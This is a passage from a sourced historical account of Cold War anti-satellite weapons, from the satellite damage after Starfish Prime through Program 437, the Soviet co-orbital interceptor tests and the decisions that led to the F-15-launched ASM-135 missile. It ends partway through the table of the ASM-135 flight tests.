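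The electrons wore down the satellites' solar cells. A normally designed satellite ran short of power once its cells fell to about 80 per cent of their intended output. Wenaas (1978), in *Spacecraft Charging Effects on Satellites Following Starfish Event*, estimated that the British-American research satellite Ariel received about 780 times the natural flow of electrons behind a thin layer of material such as a solar panel, and the American research satellite TRAAC about 1,300 times. Test cells on TRAAC and its companion, Transit 4B, had lost about 17 per cent of their output in the 236 days before the explosion and lost another 22 per cent in the next 25 days.

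| Satellite | What happened after the test | Was Starfish Prime the cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Ariel | Power shortages within five days; failed in November 1962 | Yes |
| Transit 4B (navigation) | Stopped on 2 August 1962 | Yes |
| TRAAC | Stopped in mid-August 1962 | Yes |
| OSO 1 (solar observatory) | Lost solar power; sent data until May 1964 | Probably shortened its life |
| Telstar 1 | Command faults from August 1962; failed in February 1963 | Uncertain |
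| Injun 1 (radiation research) | Worked until December 1962 | No damage reported |

Estimates of the total losses differ. Stassinopoulos (2015), in *The STARFISH Exo-atmospheric, High-altitude Nuclear Weapons Test*, counts seven satellites lost within months, including Telstar. Wenaas firmly attributes only three failures to the test, but his list leaves out Soviet satellites and those with secret payloads. He found that nobody had conclusively established why Telstar's command system failed. Telstar was launched the day after Starfish Prime and also flew through radiation from three Soviet high-altitude explosions that October and November.

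Hess and Wenaas both trace the power failures to the trapped electrons. Chun blames the damage on the electromagnetic pulse, but that brief burst of energy from the explosion does not explain why the solar cells weakened over several weeks.

### Nike Zeus and Thor

The Army's system came first. In May 1962 McNamara approved converting Nike Zeus, a missile built to intercept other missiles, into an anti-satellite weapon called Program 505. The Army based it on Kwajalein, an atoll in the Marshall Islands. The missile carried a 400-kiloton warhead and could reach about 280 km, high enough to attack some reconnaissance satellites but little else. Because it used solid fuel, it could launch almost at once.

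In May 1963 a Nike Zeus passed close to an orbiting Agena rocket stage, and the Army kept one missile ready from that summer. McNamara wanted to be able to order a satellite destroyed "by a phone call". The Army tested the system at least eight times, and several tests failed. McNamara ordered the system shut down in 1964 in favour of the Air Force's weapon, although some accounts say the Army system did not finally close until 1966 or 1967.

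The Air Force used Thor missiles for its weapon, Program 437. It had proposed such a missile in February 1962, and the Starfish Prime results strengthened its case. McNamara approved the project that November, the month Ariel failed. Crews used ground equipment from closed Thor bases in England, according to *Antisatellite Systems*, an Air Force history.

Chun gives the warhead's yield as 1.44 megatons and its lethal radius as five miles (8 km). The Air Force promised to bring it within three nautical miles (5.6 km) of the target, well inside that radius. In the missile's first test, in February 1964, a Thor intercepted a spent rocket stage at about 1,000 km, so the reach of perhaps 400 miles (640 km) given in *The History of US Anti-Satellite Weapons* is too low. Chun gives a ceiling of about 1,340 km for a version that carried a camera.

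Three of the four initial tests succeeded, none with a live warhead. The fourth failed in May 1964 when exhaust flames burned through a cable, but the commander declared the system ready for use. From June, two nuclear-armed Thor missiles were on 24-hour alert on Johnston Island. In a training launch in April 1965, a dummy warhead passed within 1.6 km of a dead navigation satellite. The Air Force had tested the system 16 times by 1970.

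Even with a missile on alert, the Air Force needed 6 to 12 hours to track a satellite and calculate an intercept, and the crew then had a five-second launch window. A Thor on one inspection test reached its target in about eight minutes. The delay before launch made the missile a poor defence against a Soviet warhead that flew only part of an orbit, which would probably have landed before the crew could fire. After a launch, the crew needed at least 15 days to prepare the site for another mission.

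### The problem of using a nuclear interceptor

Firing a Program 437 missile with a live warhead would have nearly repeated Starfish Prime. The rocket and launch site were the same, and the warhead was about as powerful. The explosion would probably have created another radiation belt, with the same danger to American satellites.

An explosion near Johnston Island would also have had especially long-lasting effects. Stassinopoulos explains that the island's low latitude put most of the Starfish electrons into the inner radiation belt, where some lasted for years. The Soviet test of 28 October 1962 took place at a higher latitude and sent its electrons farther out. Hess found that they lasted about a week on average.

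The radiation would also have endangered astronauts. Hess calculated that an astronaut about 1,600 km above the equator soon after Starfish Prime would have received 24 roentgens an hour, even inside a well-shielded capsule. At that rate, the astronaut would have received a lethal dose in less than a day. Hess warned that large explosions could create a belt more than a thousand times as intense.

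Engineers could make satellites more resistant to this radiation. Telstar had tougher solar cells than Ariel, and Injun 1 could keep working despite a larger loss of power. But these measures could not protect satellites already in orbit without them, and the explosion itself could still have started a nuclear war. Chun points out that the Soviet Union might have taken it for the start of an American first strike. Firing the weapon would also have broken the Limited Test Ban Treaty.

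From 1965 the Air Force tested a version of Program 437 that carried no warhead and photographed satellites with a camera taken from the CORONA reconnaissance programme. It photographed American rocket stages, and the Air Force scheduled a flight past a Soviet satellite for April 1966. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the United States Intelligence Board vetoed the flight as too provocative. The board feared that the Soviet Union would treat any launch from Johnston Island as a nuclear attack on its satellites. A second launch site would have cost too much, and the Air Force cancelled the camera version that November.

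These dangers might have been acceptable if a Soviet bomb in orbit had been about to fall on an American city, but they would have been much harder to justify for destroying a camera satellite. The weapon therefore made sense mainly against orbital bombs, a threat that never appeared.

Soviet designers also considered a nuclear warhead for their interceptor but rejected it because it would have destroyed their own satellites too, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nuclear Weapons In Space*. The institute says the Americans reached the same conclusion after Starfish Prime, though the United States deployed Program 437 two years later.

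### The retirement of Program 437

Program 437 lost its priority as the Vietnam War drew away money and staff. Salt spray and humidity corroded the missiles, which stood on open pads beside the ocean. In 1969 the Air Force cut the security force and decided to move the warheads from the launch pads into storage. In May 1970 the Pentagon ordered the programme to shut down. A small caretaker staff stayed on the island, and the Air Force would have needed 30 days to prepare a launch. In August 1972 Hurricane Celeste destroyed the launch facilities and guidance computer. The programme formally ended on 1 April 1975, when the Air Force retired its warheads.

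A later government report on arms control gave two reasons for the closure: the Soviet Union had never deployed orbital bombs, and using the weapon would probably have damaged American satellites. *The United States and Soviet ASAT Programs* adds that the system could not cope with the growing number of Soviet military satellites.

*The History of US Anti-Satellite Weapons* speculates that the retirement was also a tacit suggestion that the Soviet Union stop its own tests. Its evidence is that officials in 1979 spoke of unilateral American gestures that Moscow had not matched, but it does not show that they meant this retirement. The timing makes a deliberate signal less likely, because the Pentagon ordered the shutdown in 1970, while the Soviet Union was still in its first series of tests. When the program formally ended five years later, the weapon had barely been usable since the hurricane.

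After April 1975 the United States had no weapon dedicated to destroying satellites. Later that year it deployed nuclear-armed missile interceptors at Grand Forks, North Dakota, which might have been able to hit satellites in low orbit, but it shut them down within months because they were costly and ineffective. Its long-range nuclear missiles could still have been used against satellites, with the same risks as Program 437. Pentagon researchers were already working on a non-nuclear interceptor that would guide itself to the target.

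## The Soviet satellite interceptor and its tests, 1963–1982

When the United States retired Program 437 in 1975, the Soviet Union already had an anti-satellite weapon in service, the Istrebitel Sputnikov ("destroyer of satellites"), or IS. The IS carried conventional explosives, so it avoided the dangers of Program 437's nuclear warheads. But it had to get much closer to its target than the American missiles did, which made it slow to use and hard to perfect.

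### Origins in Chelomei's bureau

Vladimir Chelomei headed OKB-52, a Soviet bureau that designed missiles and spacecraft. Chelomei conceived a satellite destroyer in 1959, according to memoirs by Nikita Khrushchev's son Sergei. RussianSpaceWeb's *IS anti-satellite system* describes a meeting in Crimea in April 1960 at which Chelomei presented his plans to Khrushchev. Khrushchev approved the UR-200, a rocket Chelomei was offering as both a long-range missile and a launcher for the interceptor. The government ordered the anti-satellite system in March 1961. Chelomei's bureau designed the spacecraft, while KB-1, a bureau that worked on missile defence, took charge of the whole system and developed its radar and command link.

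An official Russian source published after the Cold War presents the decision as a response to American "militarization of space". RussianSpaceWeb concludes that the target was American spy satellites and that the Soviet Union was not simply copying American anti-satellite weapons. This is consistent with the defence minister Rodion Malinovsky's announcement in February 1963 that his forces had the task of combating attempts to reconnoitre the country from space. The air-defence forces set up an anti-space branch in 1964, according to *The History of US Anti-Satellite Weapons*.

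The first prototype, Polyot 1 ("flight"), went into orbit on 1 November 1963. The UR-200 was late, so Chelomei launched it on a rocket from his rival Sergei Korolev. Astronautix's *ASAT*, which collects Russian accounts of the programme, reports that the main engine fired 300 times and the small thrusters 350 times. The craft also tilted its orbit towards the equator, which takes a great deal of fuel. Polyot 2 followed in April 1964 and, like Polyot 1, had no target.

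Polyot 1, the Soviet Union's first test of a way to destroy spy satellites, flew in the same autumn that Soviet diplomats stopped pressing for a ban on them.

Khrushchev cancelled the UR-200 in 1964 in favour of the R-36, a missile from another design bureau, so the interceptor had to wait for a launcher based on the R-36. The first such launcher flew in October 1967, carrying an interceptor that the Soviet government announced only as Kosmos-185. From 1969 the programme used the Tsyklon-2, derived from the version of the R-36 that could carry a nuclear warhead through part of an orbit.

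Astronautix lists the interceptor's mass as 1,400 kg, including 300 kg of explosive. One section held the guidance equipment and the explosive, and the other held an engine that could restart many times and run for a total of 300 seconds. The explosion broke the body into 12 groups of fragments.

Sources disagree widely about how close the interceptor had to get to destroy its target. Astronautix gives a specified lethal radius of 1 km, falling to 400 metres in a head-on attack and rising to 2 km in a chase from behind. Secure World Foundation's *Russian Co-orbital Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024) gives the shrapnel an effective range of only 50 metres. Fragments thin out with the square of the distance, so a target 1 km away would be hit by about 1/400 as many as one at 50 metres. The shorter range is more plausible for a conventional warhead, but Western analysts used 1 km to judge many of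 the tests.

### One interception, step by step

In the first interception test, on 20 October 1968, Kosmos-249 attacked Kosmos-248, a Soviet target satellite launched the day before. RussianSpaceWeb lists the orbits of both craft, and the orbital periods and closing speed below are calculated from them.

1. **Tracking.** Soviet radars measured the target's path, between 490 and 551 km up, so that controllers could calculate when to launch.
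2. **Waiting.** The crew at the Baikonur launch site in Kazakhstan waited for the Earth's rotation to carry the pad beneath the target's orbit.
3. **Launch.** The rocket put the interceptor into a low orbit, between 136 and 254 km. One revolution there took about 88 minutes, against 95 for the target, so the interceptor gained on it.
4. **Climb.** The interceptor fired its engine and moved to an orbit between 514 and 2,177 km. A revolution now took about 112 minutes, and the interceptor fell back relative to the target. Controllers timed the launch and the engine firings so that the two craft would arrive at the same place together.
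5. **Dive.** About three and a half hours after launch, the interceptor came down from the top of its orbit and swept past the target roughly 0.4 km per second faster. Its radar guided the approach, and it then exploded.

At that speed the interceptor crossed 50 metres in about an eighth of a second, so the charge had to go off at almost exactly the right moment.

Later tests tried other approaches. In April 1971 Kosmos-404 entered an orbit similar to its target's and passed it slowly, about 8 km away. In April 1976 Kosmos-814 reached its target within one revolution. The shorter attack mattered because a two-revolution attack gave the target several hours to detect the interceptor and move, as Mowthorpe notes in *The Russian space threat and a defense against it with guardian satellites*. No target in the tests tried to escape.

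### The test record

The Soviet Union made seven interception tests between 1968 and 1971 and 13 between 1976 and 1982, with a gap in the second series from May 1978 to April 1980. The table takes target orbits from RussianSpaceWeb, and both Russian accounts and Western assessments from Astronautix.

| | 1968–71 | 1976–82 |
|---|---|---|
| Interception tests | 7 | 13 |
| Altitudes of target orbits | About 230–1,020 km | About 150–2,110 km |
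| Guidance, by Western assessment | Radar in all 7 | Radar in 7, optical in 6 |
| Russian accounts | 7 successes, 0 failures | 8 successes, 5 failures |
| Western assessments | 5 successes, 2 failures | 4 successes, 9 failures |

Fifteen of the 20 tests succeeded according to Russian accounts, but only nine according to Western assessments. Much of the difference comes from disagreement about what each test was for. Western analysts counted Kosmos-249 as a failure because it exploded more than 1 km from its target. According to the Russian account, that flight was meant only to test the homing and self-destruct systems, and Kosmos-252 was meant to destroy the same target 12 days later.

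Astronautix reports that observers abroad also mistook some successful passes for failures, because Soviet controllers sometimes blew up the interceptor afterward or sent it down into the atmosphere. One reason not to fire the warhead was to limit debris. The Secure World Foundation attributes nearly 900 pieces larger than 10 cm to the Soviet tests.

On some tests, however, the Russian accounts are less favourable than the Western ones. They count Kosmos-918 in 1977 and Kosmos-1258 in 1981 as failures, while Western analysts counted both as successes. They also report that Kosmos-1243 came within 50 metres of its target in 1981 but its charge did not go off. Observers who judged only by distance could have counted that test as a success.

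How close an interceptor had to pass for a test to count as a success also varied. According to *The History of US Anti-Satellite Weapons*, the US Air Force counted any pass within five miles (8 km), although even a weapon with a lethal radius of 1 km would not destroy a target that far away.

Sources sometimes disagree even about the result of a single test. According to *Kremlin satellite-killer test soon*, a 1980 newspaper report, intelligence sources said after the May 1978 test that Kosmos-1009 had come within killing range. Later Western lists record the test as a failure. RussianSpaceWeb gives the target as Kosmos-967, whereas the Secure World Foundation records a success against Kosmos-970, the interceptor left over from the previous test.

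Sources also disagree about which launches to include. Western lists counted Kosmos-868, launched in November 1976, as a failed interceptor, but Russian accounts say it was unrelated to the programme. The table leaves it out.

It is also unclear whether any target was destroyed. Astronautix describes several as destroyed, but *The History of US Anti-Satellite Weapons* states that none was. From 1971 the Soviet Union used armoured targets of about 650 kg that counted fragment hits and were built to survive up to three attacks. In tests against these targets, "destroyed" may mean that an ordinary satellite would not have survived.

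The largest disagreement about the weapon itself concerned its new optical sensor, which homed on the target's heat. Western analysts judged that the sensor failed in all six tests, but according to Russian accounts four were successes. Both sides agree that Kosmos-1174 failed badly in April 1980. That interceptor had been in long storage, as a weapon held ready for war would be, and it missed its target by about 60, 43 and 20 km in three attempts.

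Mowthorpe cites an estimated kill probability of 70–80 per cent, which fits the Russian count but is far above the Western one. A tally quoted in *The History of US Anti-Satellite Weapons* gives success rates for 1976–81 of 72 per cent for two-revolution attacks and 40 per cent for one-revolution attacks. Those rates cannot be based on the same judgements as the Western list, which has only four successes in the 12 tests of those years.

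### The exercise of June 1982

The last test, on 18 June 1982, was part of a large rehearsal for nuclear war. Kosmos-1379 passed its target at an altitude of about 1,000 km, a little over three hours after launch. Nicholas Johnson, an anti-satellite specialist at an American defence contractor, wrote in *Soviet Strides in Space* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1983) that Soviet forces reportedly fired two SS-11 long-range missiles, an SS-20 medium-range missile and a submarine-launched missile during the exercise. They also reportedly launched two long-range missiles as targets and shot them down with missile interceptors.

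While Kosmos-1379 was chasing its target, the Soviet Union launched a navigation satellite and a photographic satellite from two different sites. It had never before launched other satellites during an interception test. Johnson suggests that the two launches simulated replacing Soviet satellites that the United States had destroyed. If so, Soviet planners expected both sides to attack satellites in a nuclear war and were practising how to fight on. The navigation satellite's rocket shut down early, and the satellite burned up nine days later.

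Johnson also thought the exercise might be a signal of displeasure. It came soon after the start of United Nations disarmament talks and nine days before the first American Space Shuttle flight for the Defense Department. But a rehearsal involving so many forces would have had military value regardless of its timing, and he offered no Soviet evidence that it was meant as a message. The interception itself may not have worked. Russian accounts describe it as a success, but the Western assessment was that the optical sensor had failed again.

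### How many satellites in a day

The Office of Technology Assessment counted two launch pads, from which Soviet crews could launch several interceptors a day, each able to attack only one satellite. A study quoted in *The History of US Anti-Satellite Weapons* estimated that the United States usually had about 15 satellites working in the low orbits that the weapon threatened. If "several" meant six, or three from each pad, attacking all 15 in a war in the early 1980s would have taken about two and a half days.

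According to the same study, when the launch site passed beneath a satellite's orbit, the satellite was usually too far away along that orbit for an interceptor to catch it within a few hours, so a usable opportunity came only once in several days. If one came every three days, five of the 15 satellites would have been open to attack on an average day. If every passage had been usable, the pads would have limited attacks to six.

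| Success rate | Satellites destroyed with five attacks | With six attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 45 per cent (all tests, Western assessments) | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| 64 per cent (radar-guided tests, Western assessments) | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| 75 per cent (all tests, Russian accounts) | 3.8 | 4.5 |

On these assumptions the Soviet Union would have destroyed between two and five satellites a day. With one chance to attack each satellite every three days and a 64 per cent success rate, about five of the 15 would have survived the first three days and two the first six, and the last would probably have been destroyed after nine. Only the first attack might have come as a surprise.

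The real number would probably have been lower. The calculation assumes that the Soviet Union had enough interceptors, that its launch pads survived, that American satellites did not move out of the way, and that the weapon would work in orbits where it had not been tested. All the test targets flew in orbits tilted between 62 and 66 degrees to the equator, which no low American satellite used.

The interceptor's maximum altitude is uncertain. In tests its orbit rose to just over 2,000 km, and Mowthorpe puts its reach at 2,200 km. The Office of Technology Assessment cites a Pentagon belief that it could attack at 5,000 km or higher. With any of these maximum altitudes, it could reach American camera satellites, low-flying weather satellites and the Transit navigation satellites, but not the much higher NAVSTAR satellites or the early-warning and communications satellites in geostationary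 orbit.

American officials described this capability very differently. Richard Perle told Congress in 1984 that the weapon was effective against critical satellites in relatively low orbit. General Allen, speaking for the Joint Chiefs of Staff a few years earlier, gave it "a very questionable operational capability for a few launches". The Director of Central Intelligence's secret estimate *The Soviet Space Program* (1983) judged that Soviet anti-satellite forces fell short of what they apparently needed to deny an enemy the use of space in wartime. These views can be reconciled, because the interceptor could threaten any one of several valuable satellites but could not quickly remove them all.

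### Why testing stopped and started again

After December 1971, no Soviet interceptor attacked a target for more than four years. RussianSpaceWeb and Astronautix link the halt to the arms-control agreements of May 1972, and Astronautix reports that the military was ordered to stop testing. If so, the Soviet leadership went beyond the agreements, which did not ban such tests.

The dates complicate this explanation. On 29 September 1972, four months after the signing, the Soviet Union launched another target satellite, Kosmos-521. Astronautix reports that a fault in the target's telemetry led the Soviets to cancel the interceptor launch. Either the order to stop testing came later than the signing, or somebody planned another test despite the order.

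The military also had less reason to continue testing, because the December 1971 test completed the weapon's official trials. The Soviet Union declared the system operational in February 1973, during the pause, while engineers worked on the improved version that appeared in 1976. Restraint might therefore have played no part in the pause, since the Soviet Union had finished testing one model and was still building the next.

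Preparations for new tests were under way by 19 December 1975, when a rocket carrying a target failed to reach orbit. The first interception of the new series followed on 16 February 1976. (The Secure World Foundation dates it to 1973, which would put it inside the pause, but this appears to be a mistake.) Official Russian sources explain the series as a response to the American Space Shuttle, which the Soviet military saw as a carrier of space weapons. The Shuttle did not reach orbit until 1981, so the military would have been reacting to plans for it.

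*The History of US Anti-Satellite Weapons* also raises the possibility that the interceptor was aimed at China. The targets' orbits were more like those of Chinese satellites than American ones. Soviet tests also followed the first two Chinese launches, in 1970 and 1971, and resumed after China launched three satellites in the second half of 1975. But the Soviet Union began the project long before China had any satellites and ran its first two tests in 1968. It also launched a target in September 1972, during a gap of more than four years between Chinese launches. China may have become an additional target, but it does not explain the programme as a whole.

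A simpler explanation for why tests resumed in 1976 is that the improved interceptor needed trials. Its designers must have begun work well before the Chinese launches of 1975. Fear of the Shuttle could still have helped persuade Soviet leaders to approve the tests.

The timing of the second pause matches diplomacy more closely. The Soviet Union stopped testing on 19 May 1978, about two weeks before talks with the United States on anti-satellite weapons began, and resumed in April 1980, after the invasion of Afghanistan had damaged relations. Yet it continued to bring the weapon into service during this pause too. RussianSpaceWeb reports that the armed forces accepted the upgraded system in November 1978 and had it ready for use from July 1979. This helps explain why sources disagree about when the interceptor became operational. The Pentagon chose 1971, when Soviet forces began operating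 it experimentally, while The Space Review's *Self-defense in space* puts the date in the late 1970s.

The Soviet government announced neither pause. It did not admit to testing interceptors and described the Kosmos launches as scientific research. American officials could see that the tests had stopped, but Moscow had not told them why or promised not to resume testing.

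## The American decision to build a new weapon and the F-15 missile, 1975–1988

When the Soviet Union resumed its interceptor tests in February 1976, the United States had no working anti-satellite weapon. Eleven months later President Gerald Ford ordered one. His advisers wanted mainly to be able to destroy a few Soviet satellites that could guide missiles to American ships, rather than to respond to the Soviet interceptor. The Air Force developed a missile that an F-15 fighter could carry, and in 1985 it used one to destroy an American satellite. The Reagan administration cancelled the missile in 1988, before it entered service.

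### From protecting satellites to attacking them

Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, told President Ford in March 1976 that the United States had only a minimal research programme for an anti-satellite weapon. According to Scowcroft's *Follow-Up on Satellite Vulnerability* (1976), a panel of civilian experts chaired by Solomon Buchsbaum was already studying military satellites for the National Security Council. The panel was examining how to protect American satellites, how armed forces would use space over the next 15 years, and how the United States might build an anti-satellite weapon.

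The panel's first report, in April, dealt mostly with protection. Scowcroft wrote in *Soviet Anti-Satellite Capability* (1976) that the panel thought the Soviet interceptor could probably stop American photographic reconnaissance for long periods, possibly years, if Soviet leaders were willing to risk the consequences. The panel also concluded that an American interceptor would not help American satellites survive, and that the United States had other ways to deter an attack on them.

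In July Ford used the White House's *National Security Decision Memorandum 333* to order better protection for American satellites. The United States was coming to rely on fewer, larger satellites, so each loss would matter more. Ford wanted clear warning of any attack, proof of any interference, and enough time to choose a response before the country lost an important satellite.

He also asked about the prospects for an American weapon. Scowcroft (1976), in *U.S. Anti-Satellite Capability*, gave three reasons why earlier officials had not pursued one:

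- They had believed, wrongly, that the Soviet Union was not pursuing its own weapon aggressively.
- They had worried that preparing to intercept satellites would go against the spirit of the 1972 ban on interfering with national technical means.
- They had thought that the United States relied more on intelligence from space and would lose more if attacks on satellites began.

Scowcroft argued that the United States should reconsider all this because of the new Soviet tests. The tests disproved the belief about Soviet intentions, but the United States was still just as dependent on satellites, and Buchsbaum's panel expected that dependence to grow.

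### The satellites that found ships

The panel finished its report on anti-satellite weapons in the autumn. Robert Smith, a member of the NSC staff, summarised it for Scowcroft on 3 November in *Final Report of the Ad Hoc NSC Space Panel* (Smith, 1976). He wrote that the panel saw an "urgent need" to be able to destroy a few important Soviet military satellites in a crisis or war, because of the support those satellites gave Soviet forces. Being able to respond in kind to the Soviet interceptor would be only a "fortuitous benefit".

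The panel was most concerned about the two kinds of Soviet ocean-surveillance satellite. These satellites could locate large American warships anywhere in the world and send the positions directly to Soviet ships and submarines, which could fire missiles at targets beyond the horizon. Without the satellites, Soviet commanders would have had to search with submarines and long-range Bear aircraft, which covered less of the sea and which the American fleet could already fight. The panel thought the danger to the fleet alone justified an anti-satellite weapon.

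It may have overstated that danger, because the Soviet Union usually had so few of these satellites in orbit that it could see any given ship only occasionally. But their small number also made the satellites attractive targets, since a few successful shots could end the coverage until the Soviet Union launched replacements.

The panel's requirements matched this limited task. It wanted a weapon by the end of 1980 that could intercept 6 to 10 low satellites in a week and reach a newly launched one within about a day. The Air Force's Aerospace Defense Command had earlier asked for the ability to destroy 20 low, 5 medium-altitude and 15 high satellites within 24 hours, at least 28 times the rate the panel wanted.

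The United States could want to destroy ocean-surveillance satellites without wanting to blind the Soviet Union to a nuclear attack, because these satellites gave no warning of one. The 1972 agreements did not protect them either. Smith added that no high Soviet satellite directly threatened the United States, and that early-warning satellites "would not be attacked indiscriminately in any event". The panel was less clear about camera satellites, which it listed as possible targets in some circumstances even though the agreements protected them when they verified arms control.

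Soviet planners could have made the same case for attacking American satellites. The panel's April report had noted that the Soviet interceptor could reach the US Navy's ocean-surveillance satellites, and the 1972 agreements did not protect those either.

### Why the panel rejected relying on restraint

Buchsbaum's panel considered whether the United States could do without a weapon and rely on diplomacy to restrain the Soviet Union in a crisis. It rejected the idea for four reasons:

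1. The Soviet Union would be the only country with a working weapon.
2. Nobody could verify a limit on possessing such weapons.
3. Many of the American satellites at risk supported military forces, so the 1972 agreements did not protect them.
4. Soviet leaders would decide whether to attack according to the military value of doing so, whether or not the United States had a weapon of its own.

The panel also advised against delaying the weapon for the sake of possible arms-control talks.

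Its objection about verification applied to a ban on owning weapons, not to a ban on testing them, which would have been easier to check. The claim about military value was a judgement about Soviet thinking, and Smith's summary gives no Soviet evidence for it. If the claim was right, an American weapon could have destroyed Soviet satellites once a conflict had begun, as the panel wanted, but could not have deterred Soviet attacks.

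Smith described three possible policies. In "all-out competition", the United States would prepare to attack every kind of Soviet satellite. In "restrained competition", it would build a weapon for a few low satellites while seeking limits on weapons that could reach higher, perhaps through a ban on high-altitude tests. Under the third policy, it would treat space as a sanctuary, build no weapon, and find other ways to stop anti-ship missiles. Smith rejected the sanctuary as impossible to enforce or verify. He thought the Defense Department was already drifting towards restrained competition without having adopted it.

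Some intelligence officials disagreed and wanted more study before any decision. They feared that an American programme would provoke the Soviet Union into interfering more with reconnaissance satellites, even in peacetime, leaving the United States with worse intelligence. But even the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency supported a limited weapon against satellites in low orbits.

Scowcroft presented the panel's findings to Ford in *U.S. Anti-Satellite Capabilities* (1976) on 16 December, after Ford had lost the presidential election to Jimmy Carter. Jack Marsh, one of Ford's senior advisers, urged him to go ahead. According to a covering note by Connor, another White House official, *U.S. Anti-Satellite Capability* (1977), Marsh suspected that the Soviet Union wanted to gain a lead and then freeze it through an agreement.

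### Ford's order of January 1977

Ford approved the weapon on 18 January 1977, two days before he left office. In *National Security Decision Memorandum 345*, he ordered the Defense Department to acquire two non-nuclear means of attack. An interceptor would destroy 6 to 10 satellites in low orbit within a week. Electronic equipment would disable satellites at any altitude up to geostationary orbit.

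The two methods suited different stages of a conflict. Jamming is reversible, so a president might use it early in a crisis. An interceptor gives more certain results and works against camera satellites, which are harder to disrupt electronically, but destroying a satellite is a more serious step. The interceptor programme's existence could be public, but the order took account of intelligence officials' fear of retaliation by keeping the electronic programme's existence secret. Ford's advisers did not want to provoke Soviet jamming of the high-altitude satellites that intercepted communications and radar signals.

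Ford also asked the arms-control agency to look for agreements that would restrict high-altitude interceptors, define interference, and make it less likely that either side would attack satellites early in a crisis. He directed that this work not delay the weapon.

The Space Review's *To attack or deter* concludes from these papers that the weapon's purpose was to attack Soviet satellites, not to deter attacks on American ones. An earlier account by the historian Paul Stares, based partly on interviews with anonymous former NSC staff, gave more weight to arms control and to the vulnerability of American satellites. The papers support the newer account of Ford's motive, but concern about vulnerability did help start the process. The panel began by studying how to protect satellites, and each new Soviet test in 1976 drew the president's attention to the subject.

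### Carter's policy: seek a ban, keep building

Carter wanted a treaty limiting anti-satellite weapons, but he did not stop work on the American one. His officials soon ran into the verification problem the panel had raised. In December 1977 Walter Slocombe, a senior Pentagon official, reported in *Anti-Satellite (ASAT) Arms Control Negotiations* that almost everyone involved thought a ban would be very useful, but that monitoring would be difficult and even small violations could bring large benefits. To his surprise, it was also hard to define in practice what a ban would cover.

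The Soviet lead was another difficulty. The National Security Council's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting* records that in February 1978 senior officials ordered a study of two alternatives. The United States could accept a treaty that left the Soviet Union ahead, or both countries could keep testing until their abilities were closer to equal.

That winter Carter's advisers also debated an existing directive that restricted American tests in space. Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, wanted the restriction removed. He argued in *U.S. Position Regarding ASAT Policy* that the Air Force could not trust an interceptor it had never tried against a target in space. He also thought showing a firm intention to build the weapon would make the Soviet Union more likely to accept American proposals. The Air Force could have built an interceptor from available parts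 and launched it on a Minuteman missile as a demonstration within about a year, for $50 million. Brown advised against this because it might take resources from the better weapon already under development.

Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, was more cautious, and his proposal was close to tacit restraint. His paper *US Position Regarding Anti-Satellite Arms Control* proposed that the Pentagon plan for tests but that the president decide later whether to hold them. That decision would depend heavily on whether the Soviet Union kept testing.

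Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, did not want that condition in the directive. In *U.S. Position Regarding Anti-Satellites (ASAT)*, he suggested that it remain a private understanding between Carter and Brown. Carter approved the removal, writing "ok. Tell Harold" beside the suggestion. The new directive, Carter's *Arms Control for Anti-satellite Systems* (1978), followed on 10 March. Carter had accepted a possible limit on American tests, but the Soviet government had no way of knowing about it.

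Carter set out the combined policy that May in *Presidential Directive/NSC–37*. The United States would seek a verifiable ban that did not cover electronic warfare. Meanwhile, the Defense Department would "vigorously pursue" a weapon, but would not put into production anything that a treaty banned. Some research would continue even under a treaty, in case the Soviet Union broke it. The directive also declared that deliberate interference with any nation's space systems infringed that nation's sovereign rights. It reserved a right of self-defence, which allowed officials to reconcile this principle with building a weapon.

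Carter thus gave the weapon a second purpose as a source of pressure in negotiations. But building a small, easily hidden interceptor to obtain a treaty could also make the treaty harder to police. The Federation of American Scientists' *Space Weapons Race* (1983) warned that limits on more advanced weapons would be harder to verify, which might put an agreement out of reach.

### How the ASM-135 worked

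The talks of 1978–79 failed, and the United States went ahead with the weapon. The aerospace company Vought won the contract in 1979, according to Parsch's *Vought ASM-135 ASAT* (2002). The Air Force called the missile the ASM-135.

Buchsbaum's panel had suggested that the Air Force consider simpler technology to meet the 1980 target, including visible-light or radar sensors and a slow approach to the satellite. The Soviet interceptor worked roughly this way. The Air Force instead built a missile that climbed straight to its target and used an infrared sensor to steer into it at very high speed. This was harder to develop, and the first missile did not fly until 1984.

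A modified F-15 carried the missile under its body to a launch point that ground controllers had calculated, then climbed steeply and released it. The lower stage came from an air-to-ground weapon, the Short Range Attack Missile, and the upper stage was a modified Altair rocket. An onboard inertial system, which tracked the missile's position by measuring its movements, guided both stages towards the point of interception. When the upper stage burned out, a small homing vehicle separated from it, located the satellite by its heat and manoeuvred into its path.

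The homing vehicle weighed about 15 kg and carried no explosive, because the collision supplied enough energy to destroy a satellite. At 6.7 km per second, the closing speed in the 1985 test, a 15 kg object has about 340 megajoules of kinetic energy, equivalent to 80 kg of TNT. Unlike the Soviet interceptor, the vehicle had to hit its target, and its sensor and steering had little time to work because it covered the last 100 km in 15 seconds.

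| | American ASM-135 | Soviet interceptor |
|---|---|---|
| Launched from | F-15 aircraft | Fixed pads |
| Route to target | Direct ascent | Co-orbital |
| Means of destruction | Collision | Explosive and fragments |
| Closing speed | About 6.7 km per second in 1985 | About 0.4 km per second in the 1968 test |
| Highest target in tests | About 555 km | About 2,110 km |
| Interception tests | 1 | 20 |

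The F-15 could fly to a suitable place under a satellite's path, so its crew avoided the long wait that Soviet crews faced. The American missile also gave its target far less time to escape. The Soviet weapon could reach higher altitudes, but 555 km was enough for the American missile to attack Soviet camera satellites and both kinds of ocean-surveillance satellite. It could not reach early-warning satellites in the high part of their orbits.

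The Air Force planned to modify 20 F-15s and buy 112 missiles, according to The Aviationist's *Celestial Eagle Flight* (2025). Until its missiles ran out, a force of that size could have destroyed satellites much faster than the 6 to 10 a week that Ford had ordered.

### The flight tests and Solwind

An F-15 first carried the weapon into the air on 21 December 1982 but did not release it. Five launches followed, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Flying Tomato Can* describes three of them.

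| Date | Test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 21 January 1984 | Flight to a point in space, without a homing vehicle | Success |
| November 1984 | Homing vehicle's sensor tried to track a star | Partial success |
| 13 September 1985 | Attack on the Solwind satellite | Satellite destroyed |
| 1986 (two flights) | Flights without a target in orbit | No interception attempted |

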